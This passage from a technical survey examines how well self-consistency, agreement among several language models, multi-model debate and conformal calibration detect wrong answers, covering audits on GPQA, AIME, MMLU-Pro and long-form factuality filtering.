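A model can also agree with itself on a wrong answer. In July 2026 Ding published an audit of 265,000 samples collected by 53 people as an assignment for a graduate computer science course. Each person ran one of three comparisons: GPT-4.1 nano against GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The 394 different questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Many of the questions were run by several people.

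Ding then compared self-consistency with whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, comparison and test, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The results on GPQA include the weakest:

| Model | Mean self-consistency | Majority answer right | Self-consistency of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
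| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

*Results on GPQA Diamond. The mini row without reasoning comes from the comparison with the full GPT-4.1.*

The full GPT-4.1 had the highest self-consistency but was no more accurate than mini. Its scores had saturated, with most too close to the maximum to separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that answered only when self-consistency was at least 0.8 would have answered 77% of the questions and got 48% of those answers wrong. The answers it withheld would have been right about 35% of the time, against 52% for those it gave, so the score carried some information, but far too little to support a strict error limit.

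More samples wouldn't have removed these mistakes. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to everyone who ran the question, although on average only two or three people ran each one under the same conditions. Self-consistency was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

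Ding also compared three confidence scores on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Self-consistency had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence (averaged over ten replies) had 0.21, and P(True) had 0.19. The 95% interval for self-consistency ran from 0.05 to 0.57, so the order could easily change with other questions. Stated confidence did best and self-consistency worst on another measure, the average error rate as the system answers a growing share of questions. But the stated-confidence result used only the 39 questions where the program could extract a number from the replies, and these may have been easier. On AIME, the program could extract a number for only 3 of 50 questions.

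*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers reasoning models that Ding left out. Both self-consistency and stated confidence improved with more samples, but self-consistency was consistently the weaker of the two. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. This is compatible with Ding's result for mini, where reasoning reduced the share of confident answers that were wrong, because reasoning can correct many mistakes and still make the remaining ones harder to detect by resampling.

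### Option order and the check against Claude

A model can answer multiple-choice questions consistently because it favours a position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 with each of two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini settled on the same answer in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. The accuracy figures are imprecise because the test used so few questions. Shuffling the options between samples takes little extra computation and should give answers that depend on position a low self-consistency score.

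A smaller experiment tested three Claude models on the same 48 questions, with 10 samples each. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with a consistency of 0.8 or more on 88% of questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall (63% versus 58%), and 20% of its highly consistent answers were wrong.

Ding then counted how often each Claude model shared GPT-4.1's mistakes on 46 of the questions:

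| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

*The chance rate allows for each model's preferences among the option letters. The excess for Opus 4.7 is not statistically significant.*

GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48–63% of the 46 questions, or at most 29. With either Haiku or Sonnet, 10 of the shared answers were wrong, so each pair was wrong on at least a third of the answers it agreed on, even though the models came from different companies. All four models were wrong on six questions. On one of these, every model answered D and the reference answer was B, so the reference answer may be wrong.

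These results are a warning about saturated scores, but the 48% figure doesn't apply to current models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) includes a June 2026 comparison in which one model got 85% of GPQA questions right. If that model gave highly consistent answers to 77% of the questions, at most about 20% of those answers could be wrong, because it got only 15% of all the questions wrong.

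The audit has other weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which versions of the models they used. Replies that the program couldn't read counted as wrong, and some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of the apparent errors may not be real. Ding repeated one comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and recorded versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini (0.89 against 0.82), and each was right 48% of the time, but the difference in rank correlation was too small to distinguish from chance.

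### Newer models

The most useful recent measurements for abstention come from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On questions with fixed options, two models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly, which is close to the ratio on Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard. They also calculated what happens when a group of five answers only if enough members agree:

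| Members that must agree | Answer rate | Overall error rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84.3% | 12.7% | 15% |
| 4 of 5 | 57.5% | 5.7% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 30.0% | 1.9% | 6% |

*Averages over ten benchmarks for the study's comparison groups. The last column divides the average error rate by the average answer rate.*

The average member of these groups was right about 65% of the time, so requiring unanimity removed most of the errors, but the groups declined to answer 70% of the questions. Agreement was much less reliable than average on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be extremely hard. At least three of the five models agreed on a wrong answer to 47% of these questions and on the right answer to 12%, so almost four in five majority answers were wrong. An agreement rule that is safe on ordinary questions can fail badly on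 hard ones, as can a threshold for a single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

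$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2 .$$

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counts as correct whichever label most of 100 people chose, so some of the 29 unanimous mistakes may be defensible readings.

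All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and on 22 of these they were split between the two wrong labels. A system that abstains when models disagree would abstain on those 22 rather than answer wrongly. Chen's study of 67 models from 21 providers measures how often every model is wrong, whether or not they give the same answer, so it doesn't directly measure wrong consensus. For 17 of 330 maths problems, no model gave the right answer. Each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models with complete results. But when Chen removed the options from GPQA questions, there were 10 out of 79 that no tested model answered correctly. When dozens of models guess among four options, some will be right by luck, so a multiple-choice test can hide questions that none of them can answer without guessing.

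Shared errors also appear in specialised subjects and in forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

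### What the audits can show about causes

Counting shared mistakes doesn't show what caused them. Two models may give the same wrong answer because they learned it from the same web pages, because one learned from the other's output, or because one wrong option looks especially plausible. All three would produce the same counts, as would a wrong reference answer that causes matching correct answers to be marked wrong.

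Kim and colleagues' regression shows which characteristics go with shared errors, but models from one company are alike in many ways, so the cause is hard to isolate. The most striking pair on their second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. That is hard to explain without a common origin, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

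Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Bradley gave GPT-4o the answer options without the question, and it still strongly preferred particular answers, sometimes the same wrong one it had chosen with the question. Chen compared the same questions with and without options and found that the format matters too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors followed the option letters rather than the content. But that pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a much weaker pattern remained without it. Letter preferences are therefore unlikely to explain most shared errors among stronger models.

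Difficulty is the hardest explanation to rule out. Kohli sorted items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, and difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the gap between the nine models' accuracy and that of independent voters. With ten levels on the same dataset, it accounted for 13.5%. But human disagreement measures difficulty for people, and an item that everyone finds obvious may still be hard for every language model.

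The cause of a shared mistake mostly doesn't matter when setting a threshold, because calibration counts the mistake either way. The cause matters more when trying to fix the problem, since shuffling the options can help when models favor an option because of its position, but it can't correct a false belief that every model learned from the same source.

### Choosing models for a group

A common rule of thumb is to combine models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

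$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

When one kind of hidden-state probe was used to read each model's judgement, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula helps explain why. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates from 20% to 17% without changing the correlation reduces them slightly more, to 8.0%. Coming from another company is therefore not a good enough reason to choose a noticeably weaker model.

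Tieman and Markou looked for a better measure of diversity than the company name. They gave every model the same 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' replies together, correcting for length and character frequencies, because replies with a similar structure compress well together. Diversity helped groups outvote mistakes under majority voting. The most diverse groups of five gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. Diversity made little difference when the system abstained unless at least four of the five models agreed. Under that rule the diverse groups mainly answered less often, and at the same answer rate they gave 5.0 wrong answers against 5.1.

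Chen also proves that measurements on pairs can't determine how a larger group behaves. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and there are four equally common types of question. In one case, all three are wrong on the first type and exactly one, a different one each time, is wrong on each of the others. In another case, none is wrong on the first type and exactly two, a different pair each time, are wrong on each of the others. In both cases, every pair is wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as it would be if the models' errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and never in the second.

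Voting accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the other models are useful. In the Colombian law test, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, so the developer should take answers from the best model. The other models might still help decide when to withhold those answers, which voting accuracy doesn't measure.

Without labelled questions, a developer can still detect some shared errors by asking models about opposite statements. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they share a mistake, whichever statement is true. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs on four datasets. For the typical pair of models, fewer than 3% of the claims that both models' outputs accepted were false on the dataset of simple statements like these. On the other three datasets, 8–37% were false, and the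 check gave lower bounds of 2–11% without using labels. The check can't provide an upper limit, because it can't distinguish two models that accept only the false statement from two that accept only the true one.

The most direct test is to run the whole group on labelled questions from the intended source and count how many agreed answers are wrong. If the group and the agreement rule were chosen beforehand, the binomial bound applies as it does to a single model, so 59 agreed answers without a mistake are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate among agreed answers is at most 5%. A developer who uses the same questions to choose the group loses that guarantee. Tieman and Markou's 38 models, for example, can form 501,942 groups of five, and some of those would pass by luck.

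## Experiments that calibrate a group of models

Developers can also calibrate a group of models as a single system. It is still unclear how many questions the calibrated group can answer, and whether one calibrated model would do as well.

### A debate that ends in an answer or a referral

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, calibrated the outcome of a debate between three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. Their method, Conformal Social Choice, handles multiple-choice questions in five steps:

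1. Each model reasons about the question and states a probability for every option.
2. In three further rounds, each model reads a summary of the previous round's reasoning and probabilities, then states its own probabilities again.
3. The system averages the three models' probabilities for each option.
4. Split conformal prediction turns these averages into a prediction set, with a separate cutoff for each subject and each round.
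5. If the set contains one option, the system gives that answer. If it contains several, the system abstains and passes the list to a person. If it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

The models only have to write down numbers, so the method also works with models that companies offer only through an interface.

Suppose the three models finish the debate agreeing on option A, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95. They give option B 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, and spread the rest evenly over the other eight options. The averages are 0.90 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.005 for each of the others. What happens next depends on the subject. These are the cutoffs that Wang and colleagues obtained after the last round, with a target set coverage of 95%:

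| Subject | Lowest average probability that enters the set | Prediction set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.26 | A | Answer A |
| Physics | 0.027 | A and B | Ask a person to choose between two |
| Law | 0.003 | All ten options | Ask a person, with no narrowing |

The cutoff is so low in law because the models often gave high probability to wrong answers there. To include the right answer 95% of the time, the sets have to include options to which the models gave almost no probability.

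Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, using 4,154 questions for calibration and 4,158 for testing. As the theory predicts, set coverage averaged between 94.4% and 95.6% over 20 random splits in every subject and round.

### How debate produces wrong consensus

Before the debate, the three models disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. After the last round, they disagreed on 138. The debate made them more accurate. In engineering, for example, the majority answer was right 67.6% of the time before the debate and 80.0% after it. But on 469 of the initially disputed questions (23.9%), the models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. They did the same on another 117 questions on which they had agreed before the debate, for a total of 586. A system that answered whenever the models were unanimous after the debate would have given all 586 wrong answers.

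The prediction sets flagged 81.9% of these cases, meaning that the set contained more than one option even though the models were unanimous. They also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which the models agreed on the right answer. If the system gave only the unanimous answers that weren't flagged, it would answer about 59% of all questions and get 4.3% of those answers wrong. If it gave every unanimous answer, 14.6% of its answers would be wrong.

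The averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Cases of wrong consensus | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Psychology | 68 | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Health | 67 | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Economics | 50 | 62.0% | 26.5% |
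| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 0.6% |

In law, the system caught nearly every wrong consensus because it flagged nearly every unanimous answer. It left only 18 unflagged, and 4 of those were wrong. About a third of all the wrong answers flagged were in law, so the legal results raise the overall figure, even though the flags don't help a user much in deciding which legal answers to trust.

Mathematics has the opposite problem. The majority answer was already right 94.2% of the time, so sets containing only that answer come close to the 95% target. The target allows 5% of sets to miss the right answer, which is enough to let through 31 of the 35 cases of wrong consensus. Similarly, when *Pause and Reflect* calibrated an accurate model on easy problems, the threshold had almost no effect.

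Chemistry and physics are the most encouraging subjects, since the sets there flagged most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones.

The sets flagged more of both wrong and correct consensus on other questions. They flagged 90.8% of wrong consensus and 74.2% of correct consensus on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and 87.3% and 61.6% on an extended version of GPQA. Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment in five subjects with Amazon's Nova Pro in place of Qwen and one more round of debate. The sets then flagged 77.4% of wrong consensus and 27.2% of correct consensus. However, their coverage in physics was only 90.5–92.6%. That seems too far below 95% to be the result of an unlucky split, and Wang and colleagues don't explain it.

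### Simpler warnings

A prediction set is an elaborate way to detect doubt, so Wang and colleagues compared it with plain thresholds on the same averaged probabilities:

| Rule for answering | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One option in the prediction set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability above a tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
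| Entropy below a tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

They tuned the last two rules by trial and error, aiming for 95% accuracy among the answers given on the calibration questions. The four rules are about equally good overall, but the best one varies by subject. In mathematics, the fixed threshold of 0.95 flagged 60% of wrong consensus answers and only 6.3% of correct ones, so a developer worried about confident mistakes would prefer it to the prediction sets. In chemistry, the tuned thresholds missed a third or more of the wrong answers but flagged only 5–6% of the right ones.

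Conformal calibration therefore didn't make the models' uncertainty much easier to detect. It adds a guarantee about the sets and gives the person who receives a question a list of the remaining options. The list is most useful when it is short, but in law it contained seven of the ten options on average, which saves a lawyer little work.

Judging by the published counts, disagreement between the models before the debate may be an even simpler warning. It would have flagged 469 of the 586 cases of wrong consensus (80%), and between 39% and 44% of the cases of correct consensus. Checking for it takes three model calls per question, compared with twelve for the full debate. The nine additional calls would somewhat reduce the number of false alarms. Debate tends to remove the initial disagreement, so a system that keeps only the final answers loses this information.

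The experiment also doesn't show that three models are better than one. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 review and revise its own answer over the same number of rounds. Its accuracy came within 2.5 percentage points of the debating group's in all eight subjects, and was slightly higher in chemistry. They didn't calibrate a single model's stated probabilities in the same way, and that comparison would settle whether the group can safely answer more questions than a single model can.

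### What set coverage promises about single answers

The guarantee concerns how often the prediction set contains the right answer, at a round the developer fixed beforehand. It doesn't directly limit how often a single-candidate answer is wrong, although it implies a limit. When a set contains one option and that option is wrong, the right answer must be missing from the set. Hence

$$P(\text{one candidate and wrong}) \le P(\text{right answer missing}) \le \alpha .$$

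If $s$ is the share of questions with a single-candidate set at that round, dividing by $s$ gives

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one candidate}) \le \frac{\alpha}{s} .$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, if 98% of the sets have one candidate, at most 5.1% of those single-candidate answers are wrong. If only 10% of the sets have one candidate, up to half of those answers could be wrong. The bound is $\alpha$ divided by the share of sets with one candidate, the same division that turns an overall error rate into an error rate among answers, so it is weakest when the system abstains most.

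In practice the error rate can be far below this limit. In engineering, before the debate, 26.8% of the sets had one candidate, so the limit was 18.7%, but the system got only 4 of those 130 answers wrong, or 3.1%. About 30 sets left out the right answer, but nearly all of them contained several options, so they would have gone to a person, who might have noticed that none of the options was right.

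A developer who cares about the single answers can test them directly. These 130 questions were not used to set the cutoff, so an exact binomial bound applies, and the error rate among such answers is below about 7% with 95% confidence. This bound is much more useful than the 18.7% figure, and it doesn't require prediction sets.

Wang and colleagues also tried stopping the debate at the first round in which the set has one candidate. This saves computation, but the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to it, as they point out. Each round is another chance for the set to shrink to a single wrong answer, and the rule stops the debate as soon as one candidate is left. Among questions settled before the last round, 90.0–96.8% of the answers were right, depending on the subject. The largest gain over stopping at the first unanimous answer was in law, where accuracy rose from 67.9% to 90.0%. The 90.0%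 comes from only 30 questions, 3 of which the system got wrong, so the true error rate could be as high as 24%.

A simple correction for early stopping is to calibrate each of the four rounds so that its set misses the right answer at most 1.25% of the time. The chance that at least one set misses it is at most the sum of the four chances, so wrong early answers would be limited to 5% of all questions. But strict limits make the sets almost useless. With a limit of 1%, the average set after the last round contained 8.0 of the ten options in engineering and 9.2 in law.

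Debate made the sets even larger. In psychology, the average set at the 1% limit grew from 6.0 options to 8.7. The models became more confident as they debated, even on questions they got wrong, and on those questions they gave the right answer a probability close to zero. To contain the right answer 99% of the time, a set must then include nearly every option.

A threshold calibrated on models answering alone can also fail once the models see each other's wrong answers. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (September 2026), Hu and Su found that set coverage then fell from 90% to about 74%. Wang and colleagues avoid this basic mismatch by running the full debate on the calibration questions too.

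### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

Conformal Social Choice needs a fixed list of options, which a biography or a medical explanation doesn't have. Such answers also contain many claims, any of which may be false. If an answer makes 20 claims and each is independently 99% likely to be true, the answer has only an 82% chance of being entirely correct. Withholding every answer that contains a doubtful claim would discard much correct information.

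Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed removing the doubtful claims from a model's answer and keeping the rest. For example, if a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president, is best known for ending slavery and was born in Idaho, the method could remove the false claim about Idaho and keep the other two.

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims, here three.
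2. Each claim receives a confidence score. In the best-performing version, the model writes five more answers and the score counts how many of them support the claim. Say the scores are 5, 4 and 2.
3. For each answer in the calibration set, people mark the false claims, and the developer notes the highest score among them. Here the false claim is Idaho, with a score of 2, so a filter has to remove every claim that scores 2 or less to make this answer safe.
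4. The developer picks the cutoff from these numbers by split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration answers and $\alpha$ at 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
5. For a new answer, the system removes every claim that scores no higher than this number. A model then joins the remaining claims into readable text.

With probability at least 90%, every claim that remains is true. The proof is the same as for prediction sets, because a statement works like the set of possibilities it leaves open, and a vaguer statement leaves more of them open. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" allows every birthplace in the state, so it is correct exactly when the set of those birthplaces contains the true one.

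If the filter removes every claim, the system has abstained, and the empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. The guarantee therefore resembles the limit on the overall error rate, except that the system can also give partial answers. Among the non-empty answers, the share containing an error can be higher than $\alpha$.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on the winter 2023–24 version of GPT-4 and checked the claims by hand for 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were entirely correct. Filtering out around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, removing about a tenth of the steps had a similar effect.

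When the researchers split the 50 answers at random into calibration and test halves, the share of fully correct outputs varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This variation comes from the small size of both halves, but a developer with only 25 labelled answers for calibration would be just as uncertain about the threshold.

The guarantee also covers the list of claims, not the final text. It applies to the text only if the model that joins the claims neither adds nor drops any, as Mohri and Hashimoto assume. They suggest showing the list beside the text so that users can compare the two.

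Reasoning raises a further difficulty, because its steps depend on each other. One problem asked for $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$. GPT-4 wrongly wrote that $i^{-25} = i$ and concluded that the sum was $3i$. The filter removed the false step and the conclusion, leaving the reader to work out the middle term. The partial answer is still useful, but in a longer proof the filter might remove a step that later ones need. *Conformal Factuality* judges each claim separately. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes, it treats an output as factual if each remaining claim follows from the truth. A proof with missing steps can meet that standard and still be impossible to follow.

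### Scoring claims with three models

How much of an answer remains depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) lists several ways to keep more of the answer, including a stronger model, a better score and retrieved documents. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), Noh, Lee and colleagues used several models to score the claims and also changed the filtering rule.

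Three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3) each take the original prompt and one claim as input, and output a probability that the claim is true. The system computes a weighted average of these probabilities. Noh and colleagues choose the weights on separate labelled data to let through as few false claims as possible while keeping most true ones. The claims can come from an answer written by a different model.

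The filter then considers the claims together. It sorts them from most to least credible and multiplies the scores as it goes, stopping when the product falls below a threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps the first three claims. If the scores were accurate and the claims independent, the product would be the probability that everything kept so far is true. Calibration sets the threshold, so the guarantee doesn't rely on either assumption. (The full rule sometimes keeps one more claim at random, to avoid being stricter than necessary.)

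An appendix describes the software differently, as multiplying the probabilities that claims are *false*, starting with the least credible claim. The two products can rank the same answers in different orders, so the versions aren't equivalent, although Noh and colleagues say they are. Calibration can give a valid guarantee for either version, provided that a stricter threshold only removes claims. But the argument that the rule keeps as many claims as possible applies only to the first version.

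The last change is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group of questions. With a single threshold and a target of 80%, Mohri and Hashimoto's method left 84% of low-risk medical answers free of false claims, but only 73% of high-risk ones. Separate thresholds changed these to 79% and 80%. The risk level comes from features of the text, such as length and words like "always".

The next table shows the share of all claims, true or false, that each method kept when the target was for at least 90% of the filtered answers to contain no false claim. The middle column shows results for a 2024 method by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès that adapts the threshold to each prompt.

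| Dataset | Mohri and Hashimoto | Adaptive threshold | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Experts' questions | 13% | 17% | 15% |

*On the experts' questions, the adaptive method missed the target: only 85% of its answers were free of false claims.*

The new method clearly kept more on the first two datasets. On the third, where experts had checked the claims, it removed 85% of what the models wrote. At a 95% target it kept only 10% of the claims, so a user would receive short fragments or, often, nothing.

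The first column looks suspiciously low. Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half the claims in their own biographies at an 80% target, while Noh and colleagues report 2% for the same method at that target. Noh and colleagues' biographies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, and averaged 27 claims each. GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded each claim by comparing it with passages from Wikipedia. If it marked even one well-supported claim as false, that claim alone would determine how strict the filter had to be for the whole answer. Such errors would make every method remove more claims than necessary, and would affect the single-threshold method most.

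The three models also contributed less than the method's name suggests. Noh and colleagues repeated the medical test with a score based on repeated samples, the kind that the older methods use. At the 90% target, these are the shares of claims kept:

| Risk of false claims | Adaptive threshold, sampling score | New filter, sampling score | New filter, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 49% | 52% |
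| Medium | 39% | 46% | 46% |
| High | 22% | 36% | 41% |

With the score held fixed, the new filter and group thresholds kept 7 to 14 percentage points more than the adaptive method. Replacing the sampling score with a score from three models added at most 5 points. Noh and colleagues find that three models score claims better than one of them asked once, but repeated samples seem to provide most of the same benefit.

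Group calibration missed its target when the questions changed. Noh and colleagues calibrated the method on medical answers that a consistency check had rated as more factual, then tested it on ones it had rated as less factual. The target was for 80% of the filtered answers to be free of false claims, but only 65–77% were, depending on the risk group. Reweighting the calibration answers to resemble the new ones raised this to 75–84%, but reduced the share of claims kept in the low- and medium-risk groups.

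### Seven model runs on scripture citations

A quotation is either accurate or not, so partial answers make little sense for it. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (2026), Rushdi, Khan and Akengin studied passages that language models had cited from the Qur'an and the Hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad. A 2025 competition had asked systems to label such passages but gave them no way to abstain. The researchers combined published outputs with their own runs of models from other families, for a total of seven runs. Their system takes the majority label and abstains when too many runs disagree with that label.

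They chose the threshold with an exact binomial bound, corrected for the number of thresholds they tried, on a 60/40 split of the labelled data. This bound limits the error rate among answers, which is closer to what a reader of a citation needs than set coverage. Seven votes suit this kind of bound because they allow at most seven levels of agreement, so there are few thresholds to correct for. With a 5% error limit and 95% confidence, testing seven thresholds requires 97 accepted answers without a mistake, compared with 59 for a single threshold.

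The system abstained on 44% of the passages and labelled the rest with 94% accuracy, and Rushdi and colleagues report that the bound supports operating points in that region. At 14% abstention, its accuracy was already above the competition's leading score. That comparison favours the system, since the leaderboard entries had to label every passage, including the hard ones, and were scored on a different test set whose answers aren't public. An error rate of 6% may also be too high for sacred text, where a reader may have no reason to doubt a fluent quotation. Under a stricter limit, the system would have to abstain on more than 44% of the passages, unless the seven runs were unanimous and right much more often than they merely agreed.
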